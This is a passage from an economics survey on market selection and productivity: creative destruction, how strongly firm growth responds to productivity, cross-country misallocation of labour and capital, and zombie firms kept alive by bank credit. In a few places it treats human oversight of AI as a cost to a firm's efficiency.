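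All these studies measure revenue productivity, so they may understate what new plants contribute. New plants tend to charge less, as Foster and colleagues found using price data for the eleven products.

### Creative destruction and firms' own improvements

The accounts so far classify growth by whether a plant is new, surviving or closed. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) instead classifies it by the type of innovation. In creative destruction, a firm improves on a rival's product and takes over its market. A firm can also improve a product it already sells or invent an entirely new one.

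No dataset records these kinds of innovation for the whole economy, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred them from changes in employment at nearly all private American firms outside farming between 1983 and 2013. If growth came only from creative destruction, jobs would move in large jumps as firms gained or lost whole products. If it came only from firms improving their own products, most changes would be small and no firm would close. The data contain both small and large changes, so the researchers built a model with all these kinds of innovation and looked for the mixture that fitted best.

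In the data, about 6% of large firms disappeared each year, compared with 8% of small ones, although the large firms were about 16 times the size. In the simplest model of creative destruction, a large firm has 16 products where a small firm has one, and it closes only if it loses all 16 in the same period, so large firms would almost never disappear. Large firms must therefore owe much of their size to having better products, not just more of them.

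Garcia-Macia and colleagues conclude that creative destruction accounts for about 25% of growth and that established firms improving their own products account for most of the rest. The contributions of creative destruction and of new firms both fell from 1983–1993 to 2003–2013.

This is compatible with the retail results because Garcia-Macia and colleagues study whole firms, so they treat a new Walmart store as an established firm adding a product. They also count creative destruction by established firms, which does not appear as entry. Their 25% therefore happens to match the net-entry figure for manufacturing but does not estimate the same quantity.

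Their estimate depends more on theory than the accounting results do. In the model, a firm with a better version of a product immediately takes the whole market for that product. The fitted model also implies that an owner who fails to improve a product within five years always loses it to another firm. This is not evidence that real laggards disappear within five years, because the model leaves out the distance, habit and loyalty that let inferior products keep some customers.

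### Recent official figures

The most recent OECD figures break growth down by industry rather than by firm. According to its 2026 compendium, labour productivity across member countries grew by 1.2% in 2024, twice as fast as the year before. Improvements within industries accounted for most of this growth, and shifts in working hours between industries had a modest effect in most countries.

Within-industry productivity gains include those from activity moving between firms as well as those made inside firms. The OECD divides most economies into 38 industries and ten others into only 21. If a badly run hotel closes and a better one takes its guests, the gain counts as within-industry. The 2024 figures could therefore reflect a great deal of reallocation between firms or almost none.

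### Large shares of growth and small yearly risks

The 26% is net entry's share of growth, and manufacturing TFP grew by only about 1% a year. Net entry therefore contributed roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year, even by the method that yields the largest estimate, so the 26% does not show that competition removes weak plants quickly.

Slow turnover of plants is enough to produce that. The plants that closed between 1977 and 1987 had 22% of the industry's output at the start, so plants with about 2.5% of output closed each year. The new plants operating in 1987 were about 13% more productive than the closed ones had been. Replacing plants that make 22% of an industry's output with plants that are 13% more productive adds nearly 3 log points over a decade, a large part of the 10 log points.

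A typical laggard contributed to this total only by being slightly more likely to close. If productivity follows a bell curve with a 90-10 gap of 65 log points, the 4% productivity difference between closing and surviving plants implies that being 10 log points less productive raised a plant's chance of closing over the decade from 22% to about 23%. The effect is similar to the one in the eleven-product study, and for the same reasons, this estimate probably understates the risk for a plant with a real, permanent disadvantage.

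Garages faced a higher risk of closing, but most survived from one year to the next. A publisher of car repair magazines told Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan that about 10% of the body and paint shops on its mailing list disappeared each year. Closures and openings nonetheless accounted for all of the trade's productivity growth.

Firms that stop improving can also shrink without closing. Garcia-Macia and colleagues simulate a version of their model in which firms only improve their own products. In this simulation, a firm that makes no improvement for five years loses roughly a quarter of its jobs, or about 5% a year, because its rivals' progress pushes up wages. The result assumes that customers switch fairly easily between products and that firms adjust their size without delay, so actual firms may shrink more slowly.

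### Why the accounts do not show causes

A decomposition is an identity, so its parts add up to total growth whatever made the plants grow, shrink or close. In the invented industry, the newcomer may have driven the closing firm out of business by charging less, or the closing firm's owner may have retired and the newcomer leased the empty building. The figures would be the same in both cases, but only the first is an example of market selection.

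As in the iron ore mines, competition can also raise productivity inside plants that stay open. In the American steel industry, small mills that melt scrap took business from the older integrated works during the 1970s and 1980s. Some old mills closed, but many re-equipped and cut staff. The average steel worker's mill had 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Output per hour rose by 30 log points between 1977 and 1987, and Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method attributes 93% of that to gains within surviving mills. If the new rivals forced the old mills to improve, much of the effect of competition is counted in those gains rather than in reallocation, entry or exit.

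The cross part is especially hard to interpret. A surge of orders can raise a plant's output and its measured productivity together, because idle machines start running again. Errors in reported output also move the two together. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that plants' TFP growth between 1977 and 1987 had a correlation of 0.24 with their output growth, but almost none with their employment growth. The improving plants may have won customers and needed fewer workers to serve them, or much of the correlation with output may have come from reporting errors and idle machines coming back into use.

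It is better to measure each plant's productivity at the start and see whether the more productive plants grow faster afterwards. Comparing productivity and growth over the same years cannot show which came first.

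## Panel studies of how strongly growth follows productivity

To test whether more productive plants go on to grow faster, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, combined two sets of American census records. Manufacturing surveys gave them about 2 million measurements of revenue productivity, each for one plant in one year between 1981 and 2010. A register of private employers gave the number of people working at each plant a year later, or showed that the plant had closed. The core of their regression is:

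next year's job growth = β × productivity gap + effects of size, age, year and state + random variation

The coefficient β measures responsiveness, the extra growth associated with each log unit of plant productivity above the industry average. Decker and colleagues let β vary over time and between plants of young firms (less than five years old) and plants of mature firms. They also separated high-tech industries, such as computers, medicines and aircraft, from the rest of manufacturing.

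The table gives the yearly growth advantage of a plant whose productivity was one standard deviation above its industry's average. One standard deviation is 40 log points in high-tech and 37 elsewhere.

| Growth advantage, in percentage points a year | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech plants of young firms | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| High-tech plants of mature firms | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other plants of young firms | 10 | 9 | 6 |
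| Other plants of mature firms | 5 | 5 | just under 5 |

Among mature firms outside high-tech, those that were 10 log points less productive grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly. Among young high-tech firms in the 1990s, the same productivity gap reduced growth by 4 points a year. The contrast between the two groups fits Jovanovic's theory of learning.

Much of the growth advantage comes from survival. The regression divides the change in jobs by the average of the two years' jobs, so a plant that closes gets a growth rate of −200%. In the early 1980s, a plant with a one-standard-deviation productivity lead, owned by a mature firm outside high-tech, was about 1.7 percentage points less likely to close within the year. This accounts for about 3.4 points of its 5-point growth advantage. If a closure counted as losing 100% of the plant's jobs, the total advantage would be about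 3.5 points.

Closure depends more on productivity here than in the eleven-product study. A plant 10 log points less productive than another was nearly half a percentage point more likely to close within a single year, compared with about 0.6 points over five years in the earlier-mentioned study. One likely reason is that yearly data can include a plant's bad year just before it closes, while a five-yearly census may have last recorded the plant when it was doing better.

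Productivity covers the calendar year, but growth runs from March of that year to the following March, so the two periods overlap by about nine months. A rush of orders in the summer could raise both, which makes the order of events less clear than the equation suggests. The estimates also describe mostly small plants, because the sample is weighted to resemble the whole population of plants, and the median plant had about ten workers.

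### Smaller shocks or a weaker response

Decker and colleagues tried to explain why American jobs move between employers less than they used to. Job reallocation is the jobs created by new and growing establishments plus the jobs cut by closing and shrinking ones, as a share of all jobs. It averaged 33.3% a year in the 1980s and 27.3% from 2000 to 2019, according to *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level* (Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis, 2024).

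Before 2000, most of the decline in reallocation came from retail, where large national chains replaced single shops. The chains were about 30 log points more productive and opened and closed stores far less often, so reallocation in retail fell as productivity rose. In high-tech, reallocation rose during the 1990s and fell sharply after 2000, when it was also falling in every other sector.

Jobs may move less because firms' productivity rises and falls less, giving them fewer reasons to hire or cut staff, or because firms react less to the same changes in productivity. A falling β cannot distinguish between these explanations, because in Decker and colleagues' model smaller shocks can also lower β.

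Revenue per worker can help distinguish a weaker response of growth to productivity from smaller productivity shocks. When a firm becomes more efficient and hiring is easy, it takes on workers and cuts its price to sell the extra output, so its revenue per worker falls back towards the industry average. If hiring is costly, the firm stays small and its revenue per worker stays high. A weaker response therefore widens the gaps in revenue per worker between firms, while smaller shocks narrow them. These gaps widened in both manufacturing and the wider economy, and TFP gaps in manufacturing did not shrink, so Decker and colleagues conclude that the response weakened.

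Growing survey errors could make productivity gaps appear wider and growth appear less responsive to productivity. Bils and colleagues attribute much of the widening in manufacturing to such errors. To address this, Decker and colleagues use administrative records of revenue and employment at firms in nearly all private industries from 1996 to 2013. These records also show wider gaps and a weaker response. Among young high-tech firms, responsiveness in 2013 was about two-thirds of its level in the late 1990s.

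If the administrative records understate a firm's workforce one year, its revenue per worker looks too high, and the firm seems to grow when the figure is corrected. The online appendix to the published article addresses this by using earlier figures to predict both employment and productivity. For mature firms, predicting productivity cuts the growth associated with a 10-log-point lead from 2.6 percentage points to 1.1. The response of growth to productivity still weakens over time.

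Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the years after 2000 include the severe recession of 2008–2009. The regression adjusts for changes in each state's unemployment rate, including their effect on β, but no such adjustment is perfect. Still, Cooper and colleagues' averages imply that job reallocation was only about 25% a year in the 2010s, so it did not return to its old level after the recession.

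### The published estimates

Decker and colleagues (2020) reached the same main conclusion in the *American Economic Review*, using data up to 2013. The published estimates look larger because they use a different measure of productivity, which rises when a plant is more efficient or when customers want more of its product. In one version, a 10-log-point lead on this measure was associated with 3.1 points more yearly growth for mature firms' plants in the early 1980s and about 2.5 by 2013. For young firms' plants, the figures were 4.4 and about 3.0.

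An oversight cost would lower efficiency but not necessarily demand. In the model that Decker and colleagues use, losing 10 log points of efficiency lowers the combined measure by only 6.7, because a firm that produces less can charge more. For a mature firm's plant, the loss would have reduced growth by about 2.1 points a year in the early 1980s and 1.7 by 2013, which is much closer to the working paper's 1.4.

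In the model, a firm that permanently loses 10 log points of efficiency shrinks until it has about 20 log points fewer workers. The estimated first-year response is about a tenth of that decline. The regression compares plants that start with the same number of workers, so the estimates don't imply that a less efficient firm keeps shrinking at the same rate. Most of the efficiency gaps in the data are partly temporary, though, so firms should respond more strongly to a permanent oversight cost than these estimates suggest.

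Cooper and colleagues find a similar weakening using much the same plant records. Among surviving plants, an unexpected 10-log-point improvement in profitability raised growth by 1.1 points in the 1980s but only 0.6 in the 2000s. The effect of low profitability on closure fell by about a quarter. The share of jobs at plants whose workforce changed by less than 2.5% in a year rose from 20% to 24%.

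A weaker response should lower productivity by leaving more workers at less productive firms, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The working paper estimates that by 2010 the weaker response was lowering productivity in high-tech manufacturing by as much as 2 log points a year. Across the economy, it estimates that labour productivity in 2013 would have been 5 log points higher if firms had responded that year as they did in 1996. These effects are very large for a single year and come from the ends of a fitted curve, where such estimates are least reliable. The published article reports only "suggestive evidence" of a drag on productivity. Cooper and colleagues estimate that higher costs of changing the workforce reduced manufacturing productivity growth in the 2000s by about 8 percentage points, presumably over the whole decade.

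### Most growth has other causes

European researchers often describe the link between productivity and growth as weak. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found that relative productivity explained little of manufacturing firms' growth in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, reports that efficient Italian and French firms earned persistently higher profits but grew only slightly faster, if at all.

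This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Decker and colleagues' regression, even with all its controls, explains only 6% of the variation in growth among high-tech plants and 3% among the rest. Suppose firms' yearly growth rates typically differ from the average by 40 percentage points, and one standard deviation more productivity goes with 5 points more growth. Productivity then explains only (5/40)², or 1.6%, of the variation. But across a thousand firms with the same productivity disadvantage, most of the random variation averages out, and the group would lose ground to its rivals every year.

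Dosi and colleagues also found that changes in a firm's relative productivity affected its growth more than the level of that productivity did. The model predicts this for firms that can hire and cut staff freely, since each is already the right size for its current efficiency and has no reason to grow or shrink until its efficiency changes. But the stronger link with changes may partly reflect surges in demand.

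Selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms in their data. If the same is true of American plants, Decker and colleagues' estimates overstate how quickly a large, unproductive company would shrink. But they measure growth in jobs, and a company that automates can win customers without hiring anyone. In the working paper, plants' investment in equipment outside high-tech became more responsive to productivity between the 1980s and 1990s and stayed that way, so some plants may have been expanding with machines instead of workers.

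### Why the response may have weakened

Higher adjustment costs, such as severance pay, recruitment and training, are the most directly supported explanation for the decline in plants' responsiveness. Cooper and colleagues built a model of a plant's hiring and closure decisions and fitted it separately to the 1980s and the 2000s. The estimated cost of cutting a job rose by about 9%, and the extra cost of changing the workforce quickly rose by about 19%, while the basic cost of hiring hardly changed. When they returned the adjustment costs to their 1980s level, the model no longer fitted the later data. Changes in the size and persistence of shocks would have made plants more responsive, and greater impatience among owners could not explain the whole decline.

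But the model infers these costs from plants' behaviour, so it cannot show what raised them. In the model, plants also close at 5.3% a year in both decades, whereas the actual rate fell from 10.0% to 8.3%. Decker and colleagues suggest job-protection law and occupational licensing as possible causes, but cite Goldschlag and Tabarrok, who found no link between the amount of federal regulation in an industry and its job turnover. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) argues that policy is probably not the main cause, because many other rich countries have had the same slowdown.

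Market power is another possible explanation. A firm with few competitors may respond to lower costs by keeping the extra profit instead of cutting its price and expanding. De Loecker and Eeckhout found that markups, the amount by which prices exceed costs, rose steeply in the United States. However, *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries* (Albrecht and Decker, 2026) finds that turnover did not fall most in the industries where markups rose most, which is evidence against market power as the main cause. Causation may even run the other way, because the usual method of estimating markups assumes that firms can adjust their workforce freely. Cooper and colleagues calculate that rising adjustment costs could produce about half of the measured increase in markups.

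*Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* argues that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. This would explain why productivity gaps have widened, and it would slow the imitation of new practices. It should also make each firm's lead or lag last longer, but Decker and colleagues find that about 60% to 70% of a plant's productivity gap remained after a year in all three decades. They warn that their data are not well suited to measuring this.

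Demography mainly explains the fall in new firms, because an economy whose labour force grows slowly needs fewer new employers. The IMF article names slower population growth and advanced information technology as the two most likely causes of the slowdown. But Decker and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the decline in job reallocation to the shift towards older firms. The rest happened among firms of the same age, so a shortage of young firms cannot explain it.

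### New businesses since 2020

Americans have been starting more businesses since the pandemic. *Application Accepted* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that weekly applications for the tax number a new business needs rose from about 80,000 in early 2025, which was already above pre-pandemic levels, to nearly 130,000 in December. They were about 110,000 at the end of February 2026. The increase is widespread but varies by industry. Monthly applications in retail and professional services were more than double their 2010–2019 average, while those in manufacturing were up by about 40%.

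Many people who apply to start a business never hire anyone, so the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) separately counts the businesses that go on to owe payroll tax. Gusto's *The Economy Explained* (2026), from a company that sells payroll software, reports that applications rose 15.6% over the year to mid-2026, but only 5.2% among the businesses most likely to hire. It attributes the rise mainly to people working alone, and says that 60% of new owners used AI to help start their business in 2025, twice the share in 2023.

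The fall in business formation has therefore at least partly reversed, but there is little sign that established firms have become more responsive. In manufacturing, the Economic Innovation Group's *The indicators that'll really signal a manufacturing renaissance* finds that new and expanding establishments created steadily fewer jobs from late 2022 to early 2025. Decker and colleagues' estimates stop in 2013, before the surge began. More young employers would raise average responsiveness, since high-tech plants of young firms responded about three times as strongly as those of mature firms in the 2000s. Owners who work alone will contribute to this only if they start to hire.

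## Cross-country models of misallocated labour and capital

Decker and colleagues' estimates describe one country, with one set of laws, banks and courts. In a planned economy, a ministry can keep a weak factory open for decades, and many market economies limit the size of firms, subsidise favoured ones or restrict dismissals. If such institutions determine how strong market selection is, weak firms should keep more workers and capital in some countries than in others. Economists call this misallocation, meaning that total output would be higher if labour and capital were divided differently among firms.

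### Why revenue productivity should be equal

*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) introduced the standard way of measuring misallocation. The method starts from a version of Melitz's model without trade, in which all firms pay the same wage and the same price for capital. Every firm charges σ/(σ − 1) times its unit cost, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 3, the price is 1.5 times unit cost.

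Suppose Firm F gets twice as many units as Firm E from the same inputs. F's unit cost is half of E's, so its price is too, and $100 of inputs brings in the same revenue at both firms. Their revenue productivity is therefore equal, even though F is much larger.

Now suppose something makes F act as if it kept only 80 cents of each dollar it earned. F raises its price by a quarter, and its sales fall by nearly half.

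| | Firm E | Firm F | Firm F with a hidden tax of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made from $100 of inputs | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Price per unit | $150 | $75 | $93.75 |
| Revenue from $100 of inputs | $150 | $150 | $187.50 |
| Units sold | 100 | 800 | 410 |
| Inputs used | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20,500 |

Moving $100 of inputs from E to the taxed F would give up goods that buyers value at $150 and produce goods they value at $187.50. In this model, a firm with high revenue productivity is too small, and one with low revenue productivity is too large. The "tax" could be a bribe or a legal limit on size. Cheap loans or guaranteed orders would act as a hidden subsidy.

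Hsieh and Klenow allow for two distortions, a tax on revenue (τY) and an extra charge on capital (τK):

revenue productivity ∝ (1 + τK)^α / (1 − τY)

Here α is the weight on capital. They infer both distortions from each plant's accounts. If wages are an unusually small share of value added, the model implies a tax on revenue. If the plant has little capital relative to its wage bill, the model implies that the plant faces a higher cost of capital than other plants do.

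When productivity and the distortions are lognormally distributed, the loss in log industry TFP is σ/2 times the variance of log revenue productivity. Doubling the standard deviation of log revenue productivity therefore quadruples the loss.

### What China and India could gain

Hsieh and Klenow applied the model to about 40,000 Indian plants a year, from 100,000 to at least 200,000 Chinese firms, and over 160,000 American plants in each census. They set σ at 3, dropped the top and bottom 1%, and calculated how much TFP would rise if revenue productivity were equal within each industry.

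| | United States, 1997 | China, 2005 | India, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-10 ratio of revenue productivity | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| TFP gain from removing all gaps | 43% | 87% | 128% |
| TFP gain from matching the American gaps | | 30% | 59% |

The last row is more useful because the American gaps include survey errors and other things the model leaves out. If those are equally important everywhere, dividing by the American gain removes them. Over all the years studied, the gain from matching the United States was 30% to 50% in China and roughly 40% to 60% in India. Gains of that size would account for about half of China's manufacturing TFP gap with the United States and a third of India's. Output would rise by more than TFP if higher productivity attracted investment.

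The gains depend heavily on σ. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases the gain from removing all gaps to 184% in China and 230% in India.

China's allocation of labour and capital improved by about 2% a year between 1998 and 2005, accounting for perhaps a third of its industrial TFP growth. India's allocation worsened between 1987 and 1994, even though the government was loosening its controls on industry.

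### Whether the productive firms are the large ones

*Cross-Country Differences in Productivity* (Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta, 2013) uses a more direct measure. It applies Olley and Pakes's split to manufacturing output per worker in eight countries. The table gives the covariance, which is positive when the more productive firms are larger, and the spread of revenue TFP. Both are in log points and mostly averaged over 1993 to 2001.

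| | Size-productivity covariance | Change from 1992–96 to 1997–2001 | Standard deviation of revenue TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51 | +9 | 39 |
| Netherlands | 30 | +11 | 15 |
| Germany | 28 | +14 | |
| France | 24 | | 23 |
| Hungary | 16 | +18 | 92 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | +6 | 42 |
| Slovenia | 4 | +16 | 22 |
| Romania | −3 | +25 | 55 |

In Romania, productive firms were no larger than unproductive ones, as one might expect soon after central planning. The covariance between firm size and productivity then rose quickly in all three former planned economies. It also rose in Britain, to about 35 in a later round of data.

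The spread of revenue productivity ranks the countries quite differently. By Hsieh and Klenow's reasoning, Slovenia would have had less misallocation than the United States. Bartelsman and colleagues prefer the covariance partly because random errors in reported sales widen the spread but leave the covariance about the same. Errors in reported employment do lower the covariance, because overstating a firm's workforce makes the firm look both larger and less productive.

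The American figure of 51 is far above the 5 or 6 log points that Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found for TFP. Output per worker also depends on equipment, and large firms tend to have more equipment per worker, so the figure of 51 overstates how closely size follows efficiency.

To estimate how much a weak link between firm size and productivity lowers consumption, Bartelsman and colleagues built a model in which hidden taxes fall most heavily on productive firms. In the model, consumption is 3% to 7% below the American level in western Europe and 7% to 12% below it in the three eastern countries. The researchers assume that the United States has no distortions and that distortions explain every difference in covariance, which they call a "heroic assumption". The model also does not reproduce the spreads in the last column.

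### Prices that only partly follow costs

Revenue productivity is equal across untaxed firms only if a firm that becomes 1% more efficient cuts its price by exactly 1%. For this to happen, customers must be equally sensitive to price at every level of sales, and unit costs must stay the same as a firm expands. Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson (2018), in *Misallocation Measures*, tested the prediction on the eleven plain products. Prices fell by only 0.45% for each 1% of extra efficiency, and the prediction failed for every product.

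A plant that is 10% more efficient therefore has revenue productivity about 5% higher, which counts as a hidden tax under Hsieh and Klenow's method. Strong demand has a similar effect. Haltiwanger and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.09 between physical productivity inferred from sales using this method and physical productivity calculated from actual quantities.

The supposedly taxed plants were also less likely to close than others, although a real tax should make closure more likely. Among plants with the same efficiency and demand, however, those with high revenue productivity were more likely to close. The measure therefore seems to contain some real distortion, but in the raw data the advantages of plants with higher efficiency and demand outweigh it. When Haltiwanger and colleagues fitted a model with more flexible demand, large distortions remained.

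Even an accurate measure of the spread would not be enough to calculate the loss. In one set of simulations, industries with the same spread lost 12.5%, 25% or 50% of their potential benefit to society, depending on the costs of entering and operating. The main simulation has no hidden taxes, yet only about 5% of new firms quit after learning how good they are, when about half should. Competition can therefore leave too many weak firms in business even where the state does nothing to protect them.

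Hsieh and Klenow had considered whether large firms charge higher markups. They argued that this would make revenue productivity rise with size everywhere, whereas it does so in India and mostly in China, but if anything falls with size in the United States. This argument supports their comparison between countries more than their estimate for any one country. The test of prices also can't rule out hidden taxes that fall mainly on efficient plants, since these too would keep prices from falling fully.

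The two interpretations are hard to separate in ordinary data. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared the measure that economists interpret as distortion with one meant to capture a plant's real strengths. In American manufacturing, the two measures were highly correlated and had similar relationships with growth.

### Firms that have not caught up with events

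Adjustment costs can also look like hidden taxes. A factory whose product suddenly becomes popular has high revenue productivity until it can install more equipment, though no policy is holding it back. Using data from 40 countries, Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2014) found in *Dynamic Inputs and Resource (Mis)Allocation* that industries with more volatile productivity had wider gaps in the return on capital. In their model, differences in volatility explain 80% to 90% of the variation in these gaps across industries and countries.

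Hsieh and Klenow doubt that differences in the size of shocks explain their results. They found that shocks to plants' profitability were only 1% larger in China than in the United States and 10% larger in India, while the log 90-10 gap in revenue productivity was about a third wider in both countries.

David and Venkateswaran (2019), in *The Sources of Capital Misallocation*, separate the effect of adjustment costs from that of uncertainty, which arises because owners must invest before they know how the year will turn out. Together these explain only a modest part of the gaps in value added per unit of capital among Chinese manufacturers. Most of the rest comes from permanent differences between firms and from factors that vary with productivity. Adjustment costs matter more for large American firms, but other factors still explain most of the gaps between them. These results don't directly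 contradict Asker and colleagues, who explain why gaps are wider in some places than in others, not the whole gap in one country.

*Productivity Shocks and Input Misallocation* (Luparello, 2026) finds that, in six European countries, shocks that hit after firms have committed their capital and labour explain about 20% of the variation in the gap between capital's return and its price. The figure for labour is 5%, because wages absorb most of the shock.

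Permanent differences need not come from policy either. Klenow (2022) notes in lecture slides that much of the American variation in value added per unit of capital is between plants of the same firm. A bank that refuses a company credit, or a ministry that favours it, would not obviously create gaps between that company's plants.

### Clean and less clean data

Comparing other countries with the United States removes the effect of survey errors only if their data are about as accurate as American data. The US Census Bureau edits its data unusually heavily, and Rotemberg and White found that this editing greatly reduces measured misallocation. Misallocation may therefore look lower in the United States partly because of the editing.

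Hsieh and Klenow's checks for errors were inconclusive. When they dropped twice as many extreme plants, the gain from removing all gaps fell from 87% to 69% in China and from 128% to 106% in India. Bils and colleagues, by contrast, attribute a larger share of the variation to errors in the United States than in India.

### Frictions with direct evidence

Some of the clearest evidence of misallocation concerns state ownership. Hsieh and Klenow found that revenue productivity was about 40% lower in Chinese state-owned plants than in private domestic ones, which is consistent with subsidies keeping the state plants open. The state-owned share of plants fell from 29% in 1998 to 8% in 2005, as some of the worst plants closed and the survivors improved. The narrowing gap between state and other plants accounts for about 39% of the improvement in China's allocation. In *Growth, development, and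 structural change at the firm-level*, Heinrich, Yang and Dai (2021) also report that state firms were catching up until at least 2007, but note that productivity varies widely within each type of ownership.

India had rules that limited the size of plants in some industries. On average, these rules covered 21% of an industry's value added, and gaps in revenue productivity between plants were wider where they covered more. Plants in many industries also needed licences until a reform in 1991. Before the reform, revenue productivity was about 120 log points higher in plants whose efficiency was growing fastest than in those where it was growing slowest, which suggests that the fastest-improving plants could not get the inputs to expand. After the reform, the difference was about 60 log points.

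The evidence on job protection is mixed. Hsieh and Klenow cite a McKinsey study of Brazil, where labour rules raised costs for supermarkets but not for informal shops, which kept a large share of the market despite their low productivity. But their own index of Indian labour regulation had no significant relationship with productivity gaps between firms.

Credit is a plausible cause of misallocation, and a separate literature studies bank support for weak borrowers. Foreign-owned plants in China had higher physical productivity but lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones. Their lower revenue productivity could reflect easier borrowing or special treatment in export zones. But most of the potential gains from reallocation remain when Hsieh and Klenow attribute every difference in the mix of capital and labour to technology. Expensive capital alone therefore cannot explain most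 of the misallocation they measure, though a shortage of credit that limits hiring as well as investment might.

Ownership, age, size and region together explain less than 10% of the variation in revenue productivity in China and less than 5% in India, so most of the variation counted as misallocation in the model still has no identified cause.

### How far institutions set the strength of selection

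The rise in eastern Europe's covariance is the best evidence here that institutions matter, because it compares each country with itself over time. Romania's covariance rose by 25 log points in about five years, or about 5 a year. Some of that rise may come from large firms improving, so it does not measure how fast competition removed laggards.

Hsieh and Klenow's data suggest that institutions have more effect on which plants grow than on which plants close. Labour and capital moved towards plants with higher revenue productivity in China, India and the United States, but most strongly in the United States. The link between low revenue productivity and closure was no stronger there. A plant with revenue productivity 100 log points lower was 1.1 percentage points more likely to close in both China and the United States, and 1.9 points more likely in India. These effects are much smaller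 than those Decker and colleagues found, probably in part because the methods differ. Reforms in China and India may also have closed many plants that had survived on state support.

A government could also use subsidies to protect firms that keep humans in control of AI. In Hsieh and Klenow's model, a subsidy worth 11% of revenue would restore the sales of a firm that loses 10% of its efficiency to human oversight. Society would still lose that efficiency, and the firm would depend on continued political support. Many of China's state-owned plants lost such support within seven years.

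## Loan and balance-sheet data on zombie firms

Banks can also keep unprofitable firms open. Economists call a firm a zombie if it stays in business despite persistently earning too little to cover the interest on its debts. They can use company accounts and loan records to track how long such firms last.

A modest loss of output from human oversight could turn an indebted firm into a zombie. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million, operating costs of $90 million and interest payments of $4 million. Its operating profit of $10 million covers its interest 2.5 times. If oversight cuts its output by 8% and nothing else changes, operating profit falls to $2 million, which covers only half the interest. The firm would still be well within the normal range of productivity for its industry.

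### Three ways to identify a zombie

The simplest test for a zombie firm uses interest cover, which is operating profit divided by interest payments. *The Walking Dead?* (Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot, 2018), a study by OECD economists, counts a firm as a zombie if it is at least ten years old and its interest cover has been below one for three years in a row. The age limit leaves out start-ups that have yet to make a profit.

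*Corporate zombies* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses share prices instead of firm age to identify zombies. It counts a firm as a zombie if, for two years, its interest cover is below one and its Tobin's q, the market value of its assets divided by the cost of replacing them, is below the industry median. The Tobin's q condition leaves out firms that lose money now but that investors expect to do well.

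A third approach ignores profits and looks for cheap credit. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, calculated the least interest that even a very safe borrower would pay:

minimum interest = short-term loans × short-term prime rate + long-term loans × average long-term prime rate over five years + bonds × lowest recent rate on convertible bonds

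The prime rate is what banks charge their best customers. If a firm has ¥10 billion of short-term loans when that rate is 2%, and ¥20 billion of long-term loans when the five-year average is 3%, its minimum interest is ¥0.8 billion. If it pays only ¥0.5 billion, somebody is probably subsidising it. Caballero and colleagues did not identify zombies by their profits because they wanted to test whether zombies harm an industry, and an industry full of firms chosen for low profits would look unhealthy by definition.

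Their test misses some support, such as a new loan at a normal rate that lets a firm repay an old one. The results also depend on the exact definition of a zombie. In 2002, zombies held 15% of the assets of listed Japanese firms under the main definition, 9% if a firm had to meet the test three years running, and 28% under the broadest variant.

Banerjee and Hofmann applied versions of all three definitions to the same data, which cover almost 32,000 listed firms in 14 rich countries.

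| Definition | Zombies as a share of listed firms, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Low interest cover and low market value for two years | 15% |
| The same, for three years | about 12% |
| The same as the first, without commodity and mining firms | 11% |
| Low interest cover for three years, firm at least ten years old | about 17% |
| Low interest cover and unusually cheap credit | just above 10% |

By the first definition, the share had been only 4% in the late 1980s. The other definitions also show a long-run rise, though they diverge after the 2008 financial crisis. Zombies under the age-based and cheap-credit definitions have a higher average Tobin's q than other firms, so investors evidently did not expect all of them to fail.

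The measured share of zombies depends as much on which firms are counted as on how a zombie is defined. About 30% of listed firms in Australia and Canada were zombies in 2017, compared with 3% in Japan, and more than two-thirds of the Australian and Canadian zombies were commodity firms. Listed zombies are also small. They made up 15% of firms but had only 8% of the capital and 5% of the employees.

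In Adalet McGowan and colleagues' data, which include unlisted firms, firms with at least 250 employees were nearly twice as likely to be zombies as those with fewer than 20, perhaps because banks and governments are more willing to rescue a big employer. In Italy in 2013, zombies accounted for 6% of firms, 10% of jobs and 19% of capital.

*Zombie firms in emerging Asia* (Hofmann, Liu and Shim, 2026) gives the newest figures, covering ten economies including China, India and Korea. By the three-year interest test, zombies rose from about 11% of firms in 2008 to 17% in 2021, when they held 13% of all firms' assets and owed 20% of all firms' debt.

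### Why banks renew bad loans

Japanese share prices fell about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land prices later fell by about half. Many borrowers could no longer repay their loans, and their collateral was worth much less. International rules required banks to keep a minimum amount of capital, meaning their own funds that absorb losses. A bank that called in a bad loan had to record the loss, which could take its capital below the minimum.

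Many banks therefore renewed the loans, a practice called evergreening, and hoped that the borrowers would recover or the government would step in. Easing a loan's terms could also reduce the reserves a bank had to hold against it. Caballero and colleagues report that banks usually had to hold reserves of 70% against a loan classed as at risk, but at most 15% against one they had restructured, a difference of at least ¥5.5 billion on a ¥10 billion loan. The government also pressed banks to lend more to small and medium-sized firms.

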